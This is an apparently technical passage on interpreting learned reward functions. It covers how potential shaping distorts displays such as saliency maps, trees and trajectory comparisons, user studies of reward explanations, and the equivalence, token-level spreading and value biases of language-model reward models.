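If an inspector plotted either network's reward during ordinary play, the curve would stay near 0 and jump to about 10 at the coin. Preprocessing could simplify almost nothing in that curve, and it would not show the rewards of 70.5 for random pixels or 0.3 for a coin overhead.

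## How is a reward shown to people, and what do they understand from it?

People read a reward function through a drawing, a printout or a description, and each of these leaves out part of the function. Shaping distorts some displays more than others, so the form that is easiest to read depends on which display the inspector plans to use.

### Values on a map or a curve

The most complete display is a heat map, which colours every possible transition according to its reward. It suits environments about as small as Jenner and Gleave's grids. If the agent could carry a key and a door could be open or shut, the same grid would need four pictures, and every further yes-or-no fact would double the number. Readers also have to add up the rewards themselves, because a heat map shows the reward for each step, while the best policy depends on discounted sums over many steps.

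A curve of the reward along a trajectory doesn't require a list of states, so it works for continuous tasks such as mountain car, but it shows only the transitions the agent made. In the corridor, an agent that moves back and forth between states 2 and 3 earns 1, 0, 1, 0 under the original reward and 5, −5.5, 5, −5.5 under the disguised one. The second curve makes this behavior look bad, since a larger loss follows each gain. To see that going right is still best, the reader would need another curve for trips to the left (−5, 4.5, −5, 4.5) and would have to discount the rewards in both.

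### Which parts of the input matter

When a reward function takes images as input, people inspecting it may want to know which parts of an image affect the reward. Michaud and colleagues used two kinds of map for this. A *gradient saliency map* shows, for each pixel, how quickly the reward changes as that pixel gets brighter. An *occlusion map* comes from blurring one region of the image at a time and recording how much the reward changes.

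The gradient suited their grids, where each pixel showed a separate object. They used occlusion for Atari games because objects there cover blocks of neighbouring pixels, and changing one pixel may have no effect. They also tried several more elaborate methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, but these performed poorly.

Both maps show where the reward function is sensitive, but not how it computes the reward. The gradient also measures only the effect of tiny changes. For example, a rule that gives a reward of 1 when the agent is exactly on the goal and 0 otherwise has a gradient of 0 almost everywhere, although the reward depends entirely on the agent's position.

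An inspector can look for the rule with *counterfactual inputs*, which are images edited by hand, such as the grid without its goal block or Filan's CoinRun scenes with the coin moved. Michaud and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and edited inputs to test them. Editing takes more time and depends on someone thinking of the right edit.

Shaping changes all of these displays. Suppose a robot's camera image includes a lamp that the true reward ignores, with brightness b between 0 and 1. A potential of 10b adds 0.9 × 10b' − 10b to the reward, where b' is the brightness after the step. The gradient with respect to brightness is then 9 in the later image and −10 in the earlier one, so a saliency map may highlight the lamp more strongly than anything else. Editing the later image to switch the lamp on raises the reward by 9, even though the lamp is irrelevant to the objective.

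Preprocessing could remove the lamp's effect, but the search fits the potential only to the transitions in its sample. If the potential is a neural network, it may give an arbitrary value for an edited image unlike any in the sample, and the displayed reward will include that value. The simplified reward remains equivalent to the original, but its output for a single edited image may be harder to interpret.

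### Matching the simplicity cost to the display

Jenner and Gleave's sparsity cost suits a heat map, and their smoothness cost suits a curve. A saliency map needs sparse gradients instead, so a more suitable cost is the average of

Σᵢ |∂(r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s))/∂xᵢ|,

where the xᵢ are the inputs, such as pixels. This cost is low when the reward depends only weakly on most inputs, and minimising it would tend to remove the lamp. The search would need the gradients of r, however, so it could no longer treat the learned reward as a black box. Jenner and Gleave's experiments did not include a cost of this kind.

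Sparse values and sparse gradients can favour different forms of the same objective. Imagine a robot on a 10-metre track that moves at most 0.1 metres per step. At each step it earns a reward equal to its new position x', measured in metres from the left end. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 times the position, the reward becomes

x' + 0.9 × 10x' − 10x = 10(x' − x),

which is ten times the distance the robot has just moved to the right.

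| Form of the reward | Staying at 6 m | Moving from 6 m to 6.1 m | Gradient for new position | Gradient for old position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New position | 6 | 6.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten times the distance moved | 0 | 1 | 10 | −10 |

If the sample covers the whole track evenly, the sparsity cost is lower for the second form, whose values never exceed 1 in size. The gradient cost is lower for the first form, with a total of 1 instead of 20. A person with the heat map would read the objective as "move right", and a person with the saliency map would read it as "be far to the right". Both readings would be correct, but an inspector who used the sparse-value form for a saliency map would get large gradients for no benefit.

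### Pairs of trajectories

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* shows people two short trajectories that start in the same state, with the average reward for each. In one example, a car that drives straight gets 4 and a car that swerves gets 2, so they can guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

The original trajectory comes from an agent trained on the learned reward. A program then looks for an alternative that gives a high weighted sum of six scores:

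- the size of the difference in average reward
- how similar the two trajectories are
- how much the pair differs from pairs already shown
- how strongly the agent prefers some actions over others in the starting state
- how realistic the alternative is, judged by whether it earns a high reward
- how short the trajectories are.

One version of the program uses a tree search like those in game-playing programs and takes about 15 seconds per pair. A simpler version forces the agent to deviate from its policy for a few steps, then lets it resume, and takes about 5 seconds.

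The test used one reward function, learned with AIRL in a grid that represents a burning building with seven people to rescue. A neural network stood in for the human reader. It was trained on 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-picked features, and predicted the average rewards of new trajectories. Its predictions were best after training on pairs from the tree search and much worse after training on random pairs, but their correlation with the actual rewards never exceeded 0.60. One possible reason is that the learned reward was noisy and often gave different values to similar-looking situations.

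Giving more weight to short trajectories barely helped the network. The paper cautions that short trajectories might still help people, who can draw conclusions about only a few features at once. Any neural network used in place of human readers is therefore a limited test of readability, because it can use 46 features as easily as a person uses four.

The averages in this display also depend on shaping. Under the disguised corridor reward, a trip from state 2 to the right and back has an average reward of (5 − 5.5)/2 = −0.25. A trip to the left and back has an average of (−5 + 4.5)/2, which is also −0.25. A reader would conclude that the two trips are equally good, but their averages under the original reward are 0.5 and 0. Shaping changes this comparison because the averages ignore the discount factor. The discounted returns differ by 1 under both rewards, because the trips have the same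 length and end in the same state. An inspector who uses this display should therefore compare discounted returns and, where possible, choose trajectories that have the same length and end in the same state.

### Trees and named components

A decision tree represents a reward function as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the agent moving right?", with a reward at the end of each branch. Some methods learn the reward as a tree from the start, and others fit a tree to a finished network. Michaud and colleagues describe one method that fits a tree to a finished network, by Russell and Santos, which ranks the features that matter in a single state and those that matter across all states. If the two rankings agree, Russell and Santos treat them as a trustworthy explanation. Michaud and colleagues, like Jenner and Gleave, worry that a tree may leave out the network's faults.

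Shaping makes this danger worse, because a tree that fits the reward's values closely may be fitting mostly the shaping. Suppose the corridor's prize is for moving from 2 to 1 instead of from 2 to 3, and someone disguises it with the potentials (0, 5, 10). The rewards for 1→2, 2→1, 2→3 and 3→2 are then 4.5, −4, 4 and −5.5. The best tree with one question gives 4.25 for moving right and −4.75 for moving left. It accounts for 98% of the variation in the rewards, but the best policy under the tree goes right from state 2, while the best policy under the disguised reward goes left. If the inspector first simplifies the reward to a single prize for 2→1, a tree with one question can reproduce it exactly.

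*Reward decomposition* applies when the reward function is a sum of named components, such as one for speed and one for collisions. For each action, the agent's network learns to predict how much discounted reward each component will contribute from then on. The display shows these predictions as bars, with one bar per component for each action.

Shaping distorts comparisons between these bars less than it distorts the other displays, because the bars show long-run returns. In the corridor, the best return from state 2 is 5.26 after going right and 4.26 after going left. Under the disguised reward, the figures are 0.26 and −0.74, so the difference is still 1. In general, shaping lowers the total forecast for every action in a state by that state's potential. However, the display requires a trained agent, and its forecasts hold only for the environment where the agent trained. It also requires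 a reward with named components, whereas a reward learned from comparisons is usually a network with a single output.

### Measuring what a reader understands

A readable display is useful only if people understand the reward function correctly from it. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) sets out a way to test this for linear reward functions, which multiply each named feature by a weight and add up the results. Some of the explanations in the paper show all the weights, a selection of them, or weights for broader concepts that combine several features. Others show behaviour, such as the best and worst trajectories or the agent's choices in important states.

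Researchers have proposed four tests of how well people understand a reward function. In two of them, people say which features matter and how they rank, in their own words in one test and by choosing from a list in the other. The score is the number of features and rankings that the person's answer and the reward function share, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, suppose the reward function uses A and B and gives A more weight, while a person names A and C and ranks A higher. Together these contain three features and two rankings, and only A is shared, so the score is 1/5, or 0.2.

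In the third test, people pick the best of several trajectories, and the score is the share of correct picks. In the fourth, they demonstrate the behaviour they think is optimal. If R* is the return of the best trajectory and R_H the return of the person's demonstration, the score is

1 − (R* − R_H)/R*.

Some of these scores are unsuitable for comparing equivalent forms of a reward. People who see the corridor's prize and people who see the prohibition will correctly name different features. The demonstration score also changes under shaping. Someone who always goes left from state 2 scores 1 − 5.26/5.26 = 0 under the original reward, but 1 − 5.26/0.26 = −19 under the disguised one. The loss is 5.26 in both cases, but shaping changes the divisor. Asking people to choose between two policies with the same starting state avoids both problems.

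Sanneman and Shah then tested reward explanations with people in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Rewards with more features led to higher mental workload and poorer understanding. Presenting the reward function directly worked well at every level of complexity, but complete or nearly complete information was associated with higher workload. Explaining the reward through broader concepts was the next most effective method, and for complex rewards it was associated with lower workload.

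These findings give some support to simplifying a reward before showing it, since direct information helps and fewer features make it easier to absorb. But combining features into a concept can discard information, whereas shaping preserves the order of the policies exactly, so the experiments do not establish how much shaping alone would help. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) studies the same conflict between understanding and workload using the information bottleneck, a mathematical method for weighing a description's brevity against the information it keeps.

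In the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) analysed the results of the four tests and found two underlying components, which are how closely a person's features and weights match the agent's and how closely their policies match. Policy match is the better standard for someone reading a simplified reward, because equivalent forms may use different features. Sanneman also found that the right concepts depend on the domain and the user, so no single way of abbreviating a reward will suit everyone.

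### Does one display suffice?

Two groups of researchers found that people understood an agent best when given two kinds of explanation together. In one study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) used a simple strategy game and split 124 participants into four groups, which saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Only those who saw both described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

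In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) used a simulated motorway. Three agents drove on it, each with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched each agent in four scenes, then judged which of two reward components it valued more.

One explanation was a video of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action and then followed its usual policy for a few steps. Another was a set of reward decomposition bars, and a third combined the two. A control group saw only a summary of the agent's driving. In the first study each person saw one kind of explanation, and in the second each person saw all three. The researchers recruited 147 people online for the first study and 50 for the second, and kept 115 and 49 after excluding those who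 failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

| What participants saw | Share correct, study 1 | Share correct, study 2 | Satisfaction out of 7, study 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 0.31 | not tested | 5.4 |
| Video of the alternative | 0.42 | 0.40 | 4.9 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 | 5.06 |
| Video and bars | 0.64 | 0.63 | 5.29 |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. We estimate from the first study's published test statistics that a randomly chosen person who saw both explanations would score higher than one who saw only the bars about 76% of the time, and higher than one who saw only the video about 81% of the time. Both figures count ties as half.

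The absolute scores are harder to interpret. Amitai and colleagues describe both single explanations as better than guessing, but guessing between two components would be right half the time, more often than either group was. In the second study, participants always saw the combination last, so practice may have improved their scores on it. The first study did not have this problem and found nearly the same difference.

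People's opinions did not match their performance. In the first study, participants rated the summary most satisfying but gave the fewest correct answers with it, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. In the second, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, and one called it too confusing. Asking inspectors whether they like a simplified reward is therefore a poor way to find out whether it helps them.

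### Reading a reward function and choosing between two

A more recent study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), comes closer to inspecting a reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for an agent in a 4-by-4 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and its task was to avoid hunger for as long as possible. The reward functions depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty.

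The participants first watched 12 video clips of agents and saw a domain expert's ranking of them, which the researchers had generated from the time each agent spent without hunger. In one condition, they then had only the two reward functions and the clips to use. In another, they also saw a score for how well each reward function agreed with the expert. This *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for perfect disagreement. If the expert and the reward function both rank four trajectories without ties and agree on five of the six pairs, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Shaping doesn't change the score as long as the trajectories never end and have the same distribution of starting states.

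When participants saw only the reward functions and the clips, they picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They succeeded 93% of the time when they also saw the score, and 95% when they saw both the score and a chart of the rankings. They rated how demanding the task felt on a seven-point version of the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire. Workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the score, and to 1.83 with the score and chart.

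The 65% result suggests that a reward function can be short and still hard to understand. These functions had only two named inputs and the readers had relevant training, yet more than half of the readers did no better than chance. Three participants made no mistakes with the reward functions alone, but one of them still found it "very hard to just look at the reward function" and guess the result. Muslimani and colleagues had also selected pairs that differed in scale or range, or whose immediate rewards ranked the states misleadingly. Preprocessing might remove some of these distractions.

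The score improved people's choices, but this does not show that they understood the reward functions better. Most participants said they did, yet they could have succeeded by just picking the function with the higher score. The researchers also counted a choice as correct if the chosen reward function trained better agents, which depends partly on how easy the function is to learn from.

Two studies from 2026 put the uncertain part of a reward into words. In Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand to teach it to carry a mug. The reward was linear in four features: how upright the mug was, and its distance from the table, a laptop and a person. Before each set of new demonstrations, the robot gave no guidance, carried out the task as it had learned it so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about.

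After watching the robot, participants often misidentified the feature that needed attention, but they usually concentrated on it when the robot named it. On average, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale with this explanation, but got slightly worse with the robot's demonstration or with no guidance. Much of the gain came from the learning method, which gave extra weight to the named feature in the new demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Workload did not differ significantly either. Five people preferred the explanation, five the robot's demonstration and two no guidance.

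*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses similar explanations when people compare trajectories. Participants answer questions with and without an explanation that names the feature in doubt. The study measures the learned reward and how well people feel they understand the purpose of the questions. In both studies, the robot's designers supply the names of the features, whereas a person reading the output of a neural network has to discover which features matter.

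*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) uses a task better suited to testing discovery. People see explanations of an agent playing the video game Ms. Pacman and try to work out its goal. The possible goals include eating dots, with a reward of 1 for each, and surviving, with a reward of 0.5 per time step. Some are goals a sensible player might have, but one is not, so the task also covers behaviour that a person would not expect. The goals are still short rules that people wrote by hand.

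### An experiment on preprocessing

Participants in the studies above worked mostly with linear rewards or rewards with a few named parts. None of the studies compared how well people understand a neural reward with and without simplification. An experiment could do this by showing two groups the same learned rewards in the same kind of display, with the original values for one group and the preprocessed values for the other. A third group could watch videos of agents trained on the rewards instead, to test whether reading the reward helps at all.

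The rewards should include simple ones disguised with shaping, as well as networks trained on human comparisons. Some should contain errors that change the best policy, including errors in places an expert never visits. The participants should not know the true reward until they have finished, unlike Jenner and Gleave, who judged their own pictures.

The questions put to participants should have the same correct answer for every equivalent form of a reward. Participants could predict which of two policies has the higher return from the same starting state, or where an agent will go if its usual route is blocked. They could also compare the reward with a written description of the intended task and point out where an agent trained on that reward would go wrong.

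The experiment would mainly measure the share of correct answers, but would also record time, workload and confidence. Confidence matters because a clean picture might make people surer of a wrong answer. The experiment would need about 64 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them. Testing several rewards of each type would show whether preprocessing helps only with disguised rewards or also with noisy learned ones that shaping cannot make simple.

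## Does the method carry over to reward models for language models?

Companies that build chatbots also learn a reward function, called a *reward model*, from human comparisons. This neural network takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, the reply's score. Developers usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs the score. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and training adjusts the network until its scores predict their choices using the formula of Christiano and colleagues. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

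Nobody can draw a reward function for a language model the way Jenner and Gleave drew their grids, because there are too many possible replies. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt has 10^500 possible replies of 100 tokens.

### One free number per prompt

Suppose the whole reply counts as one action, after which the episode ends. Shaping then adds γΦ(end) − Φ(x), where x is the prompt. The potential of a final state has to be 0, so only −Φ(x) is left, a number that depends on the prompt but not on the reply. Two reward models r and r' are therefore equivalent when

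r(x, y) − r'(x, y) = f(x)

for every prompt x and reply y, whatever the function f is.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give this definition in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that equivalent reward models predict the same human choices and lead to the same optimal chatbot. The predicted choices are the same because both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt, so f(x) cancels. The optimal chatbot is the same because a chatbot can't choose its prompt, just as an agent can't choose its starting state.

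In the driving game Enduro, removing shaping could make predictions of which clip people prefer less accurate. Removing f(x) here cannot do that, so an inspector loses no information from the comparisons. The table below shows the effect of removing f(x) from invented scores for two prompts, a sum and a request for a letter of condolence.

| Prompt and reply | Raw score | Minus the refusal's score | Minus the prompt's mean |
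|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: correct answer | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum: wrong answer | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Sum: refusal | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Letter: warm | −1 | 7 | 3 |
| Letter: stiff | −3 | 5 | 1 |
| Letter: refusal | −8 | 0 | −4 |

Every comparison in the training data is between replies to the same prompt, so raw scores for replies to different prompts can't be meaningfully compared. The wrong sum has a higher raw score than the warm letter, but adding 10 to all three letter scores would put the warm letter far ahead without changing any prediction.

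Subtracting the score of a reference reply, or the mean score over replies, picks one representative from the equivalent reward functions. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work did both, with a human-written reply as the reference. The results are reproducible, but they can't be compared between prompts. The warm letter beats the correct sum by 7 to 4 when the refusal is the reference, but they tie when the mean is subtracted. Only the gaps within a prompt are the same in every column. The correct sum leads the wrong one by 5 and the warm letter leads the stiff one by 2, so the model predicts that people will choose the correct sum 99% of the time and the warm letter 88%.

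Jenner and Gleave's search would do little to simplify a language model's reward model. Under the absolute sparsity cost, the simplest form is each reply's score minus the median score for its prompt. An inspector who looks at 1,000 replies to one prompt still has 999 independent gaps between scores to understand, and any noise in them remains.

### Why the scale is no longer neutral

A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so developers penalise the chatbot for moving too far from the model it started as. Training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The best chatbot gives each reply a probability proportional to

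π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref(y|x) is the reply's probability under the starting model. Adding f(x) to the scores multiplies all these values by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are made to add up to 1. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, which does change the chatbot.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write any of the three replies to the letter prompt, and β is 1. After training, the chatbot writes the warm letter 88% of the time. Doubling the scores raises this to 98%, and halving them lowers it to 72%. An inspector can shift the scores freely but should therefore write down the factor when rescaling them. The comparisons fix the scale, because a gap of 1 always means a 73% preference.

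DPO relies on a particular representative. From r it subtracts

β log Σ π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β),

where the sum runs over all replies y. What remains is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's probability after training and before it. For the sum prompt, with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the three scores become 1.07, −3.93 and −2.93. The correct answer is e^1.07, or about 2.9, times as likely after training, up from 33% to 98%. Rafailov and colleagues chose this form because it makes training simple. For a reader it shares the main weakness of the log-policy reward, which only restates the policy.

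### Spreading the score over the tokens

Shaping can change the reward in more ways if each token is an action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) define the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The current state and the chosen token then determine the next state, so S'-redistribution cannot change the reward of any transition that can occur. Language-model training typically uses no discounting, so shaping adds Φ(s') − Φ(s) to each token's reward.

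Potential shaping can turn any division of the score among the tokens into any other with the same total. This works because there is only one route to each piece of text, whereas in a grid two routes can lead to the same square, which limits what a potential can do. Take two sets of token rewards with equal totals for every complete reply, and let Φ of an unfinished reply be the running total under the second set minus the running total under the first. Φ is then 0 at the prompt and at the end, and adding the shaping term to the first set gives exactly the second. If the totals differ by a constant that depends only on the prompt, subtracting that constant from every potential restores the argument.

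For example, suppose the starting model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "It is Canberra." half of the time and "It is Sydney." the other half. Each reply is four tokens long, and a reward model scores the first 3 and the second −1.

| Form | "It" | "is" | "Canberra", then "." | "Sydney", then "." | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the last token | 0 | 0 | 0, 3 | 0, −1 | 3 and −1 |
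| Advantage over the starting model | 0 | 0 | 2, 0 | −2, 0 | 2 and −2 |
| DPO form, β = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.675, 0 | −3.325, 0 | 0.675 and −3.325 |
| An arbitrary spread | 5 | −4 | −1, 3 | −1, −1 | 3 and −1 |

The totals differ by 4 in every row. The advantage is the change in the expected final score when a token is added. Before the city is named, the expected score is 1, and "Canberra" raises it to 3. Using the advantage as the reward is value-adjusted levelling with the starting model as the reference policy. It places the reward on the token that determines the score, whereas the first row places it on a full stop. Yet the absolute sparsity cost is 4 for both, so it does not favour the more informative form, and the logarithmic cost slightly favours the first row. A person who saw only the last row might conclude that the reward model rewards the word "It".

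Rafailov and Hejna's group prove that a per-token log-ratio can represent every class of token rewards that fits the comparison formula, provided that both replies start from the same prompt and run to the end. They also used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. They then planted two errors in a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. When they coloured each token by its log-ratio, the errors stood out and the other tokens hardly changed. They describe this as a qualitative observation that needs a larger study. The colouring also depends on the form they chose, because another potential could move the colour to any other token.

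Other researchers have built token-level rewards for training. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) assumes that a reply's score is a weighted sum of token rewards and shows that DPO then estimates those rewards. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes RED, which fits a linear regression to the reward model's internal values to estimate what each token contributes.

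Two papers from October 2026 use potentials directly. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* spreads the final score of a conversation over its turns without changing the total. *Agentic In-Context Learning* applies the usual conditions for safe shaping, which are a matching discount factor and a final potential of 0.

Some token rewards are called shaping but don't meet these conditions. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) describes a method, RTO, that combines per-token rewards from a DPO model with a score on the last token. The sum of the DPO rewards varies between replies, so adding them is not potential shaping. If the DPO model and the final score reflect the same objective, the effect is similar to scaling the reward, which matters when training includes a penalty.

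### Searching for the best and worst replies

Researchers inspect language reward models by testing them on chosen replies or by examining the network's internal values. No published work appears to have applied Jenner and Gleave's search to one. Equivalence still matters, because some of the researchers' findings would change if an equivalent reward model replaced the one they inspected.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, limited replies to one token so that they could test every possible reply. They used ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to score replies to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 256,000 tokens to score for models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. One Gemma-based model scored "love" and similar words highest,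 while a Llama-based model from the same developer put "freedom" first. Its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" scored second lowest. The researchers suspect that words for minority groups appear too often in the rejected replies of the training data.

All reward functions in an equivalence class rank the replies to a prompt in the same order, so these findings do not depend on the representative. The average score does depend on it, because a shift could bring each model's average to 0. The range of averages across the ten models, from −30.4 to 16.6, therefore gives no information about their values. The variance ranged from less than 0.001 to 12, and this difference would matter to a developer who used these models to train chatbots with the same β.

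Most of the study's comparisons avoid the problem by using ranks or slopes. For example, the researchers compared the models' rankings of more than 7,000 things and concepts with a ranking from visitors to a public website. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.29 between models and people and 0.55 between pairs of models.

For replies of two or three tokens, which are too many to test one by one, the researchers used a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. They report that the best replies to the question about the worst thing ever generally score lower than the best replies to the positive questions. This observation is less secure, because shifting all the scores for one prompt could reverse it. In one model, the top scores were 4.6 for the "worst" question and 9.4 for the "greatest" one. The distance between the highest and lowest scores found is a safer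 measure, and it was 17.1 for the "worst" question and 22.0 for the "greatest" one, so some of the difference remains.

A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), compared how reward models ranked words on 54 prompts, half about the best thing ever and half about the worst. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. The effect was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations).

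The researchers then trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model on identical data. The gap narrowed as they added comparisons, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000. In an exploratory test with a third family, Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000 comparisons. Part of a learned reward can therefore come from the network's starting point rather than from the people who made the comparisons, as with shaping in rewards learned from demonstrations. Unlike shaping, however, this part changes the order of replies to the same prompt, so it is a difference in objective that no choice of representative can remove.

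The follow-up also treats the log-ratio between two language models' probabilities as an implicit reward, defined only up to an additive constant c(x) for each prompt x. Very rare tokens can have huge log-ratios, so the researchers multiplied each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. This weighting makes the ranking of tokens depend on c(x), because adding a constant now shifts a common token's score more than a rare one's. They set c(x) to 0, as DPO does, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model.

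### Features and edited replies

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites a model's internal values as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature matches a concept a person can name. In an early test posted on the forum LessWrong, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues applied the method to small language models trained with reinforcement learning, not to separate reward models. In a model trained to write positive film reviews, 21 of 50 feature descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 before training. They caution that all their sample texts were film reviews, which may have skewed the descriptions.

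Later work applies sparse autoencoders to reward modelling itself:

- *SAFER* (2025) runs the chosen and rejected replies from a safety dataset through a reward model and keeps the features with the top rating for relevance to safety. It tests them by using them to corrupt or clean the training data.
- *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that an inspector can trace each score to a small number of features.
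- *SparseRM* (2025) picks out the directions most relevant to preferences and trains a single-layer scoring head on them.

The features that account for a single score depend on which equivalent form of the reward function is inspected. Suppose one feature is active whenever the prompt is about medicine and adds 4 to the score, and another is active when the reply cites a source and adds 1. A medical reply with a source then scores 5, with 4 of those points coming from the topic. Every reply to the same prompt gets those 4 points, so they are part of f(x) and don't affect which reply is preferred. If the inspector instead traces the difference in score between two replies to the same prompt, the topic cancels and any difference due to citing a source remains. *SAFER* has this advantage because it contrasts chosen with rejected replies.

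Comparing edited replies to the same prompt is safer still. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) starts from a pair of replies and rewrites them to change named attributes. Some edits reverse the model's preference (counterfactuals) and others leave it unchanged (semifactuals). Together, they indicate which attributes the preference depends on, although according to the paper a counterfactual cannot always be found. Because the prompt stays the same, neither shifting nor scaling the scores changes which edits reverse the preference. This would no longer be guaranteed if one edited the prompt and compared the scores before and after.

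| What the inspector looks at | Changes if we add a number per prompt? | Changes if we double all scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the replies to one prompt | No | No |
| Average raw score | Yes | Yes |
| Gap between two replies to one prompt | No | Yes |
| Features behind a single score | Yes | Yes |
| Token colours | Yes, and with any new spread over the tokens | Yes |
| Whether an edited reply reverses a preference | No | No |

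### Preferences that run in a circle

All of this assumes that some reward function fits the human choices, which may not hold even when each person is consistent. If one person ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use pooled preferences of this kind to show the limits of a single score. To predict a two-thirds preference, the gap between two scores has to be log 2, or about 0.69. The gaps from A to B, B to C and C to A would then have to add up to 2.08. But they add up to 0 for any scores, because each score is added once and subtracted once, just as potentials cancel on a round trip in the corridor.

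No representative of any equivalence class can express these preferences. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting reward model gives A, B and C the same score and predicts an even split for each pair. An inspector would read this as indifference, although people favour one reply by two to one in every pair.

A reward model can also hide such a cycle. It scores each reply from a list of numbers called an embedding, so replies with the same embedding get the same score. Dong and colleagues prove that the loss beyond the unavoidable minimum has two parts, one from giving the same embedding to replies that people distinguish and one from disagreements that no score can fit. A richer embedding reduces the lower bound on the first part, but it can expose more cycles.

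They measured both parts on synthetic data and on human preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies (MT-Bench). As the embedding grew, the loss from merging fell and the loss from cycles rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. The result also holds for DPO. Only MT-Bench concerns chatbot replies, so these experiments give little indication of how common such cycles are in the much larger datasets used to train commercial chatbots. An inspector can check the original comparisons for such cycles, provided people compared all three replies with one another.

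## Does the simplified reward show what the learned reward actually favours?

A simplified reward is useful only if readers can use it to predict correctly what the original reward favours. Michaud and colleagues compared what their learned rewards computed with how agents trained on them behaved, and found that a reward function's outputs can mislead even a careful reader.

### Wrong outputs, good behaviour

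In the grid CoinFlipGoal, a goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner of an 11-by-11 picture. Michaud and colleagues trained a network on an expert's transitions, labelled with the true reward. The network took the pictures from before and after each step as input.

The true rule needs both pictures because the agent covers the goal block when it arrives, so only the earlier picture shows where the goal was. But a gradient saliency map showed that the network's output depended mainly on the later picture. The researchers guessed that the network was checking whether a goal block was still visible, and edited pictures by hand to test this.

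| Edit | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Agent on one goal block, another still visible | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks added | 1 | large negative number |

The network had in effect learned to output 1 unless a goal block was visible, but this rule is only approximate, because extra blocks pushed the output well below 0.

In TwoGoals, the grid with a goal in both corners, agents trained on the learned reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, and the reward's outputs suggest why. The learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, which is roughly the true reward scaled down and shifted by a constant. Neither change affects which policy is best if the task continues forever. If the task stops at the goal, a small penalty per step still sends the agent there.

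The same researchers fitted rewards to two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an occlusion map showed that the reward function depended mostly on the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it depended mostly on the score display. Seaquest updates the displayed score as soon as the player earns a point, so the network only had to detect that the digits had changed. Breakout updates the score one step too late for this shortcut to work.

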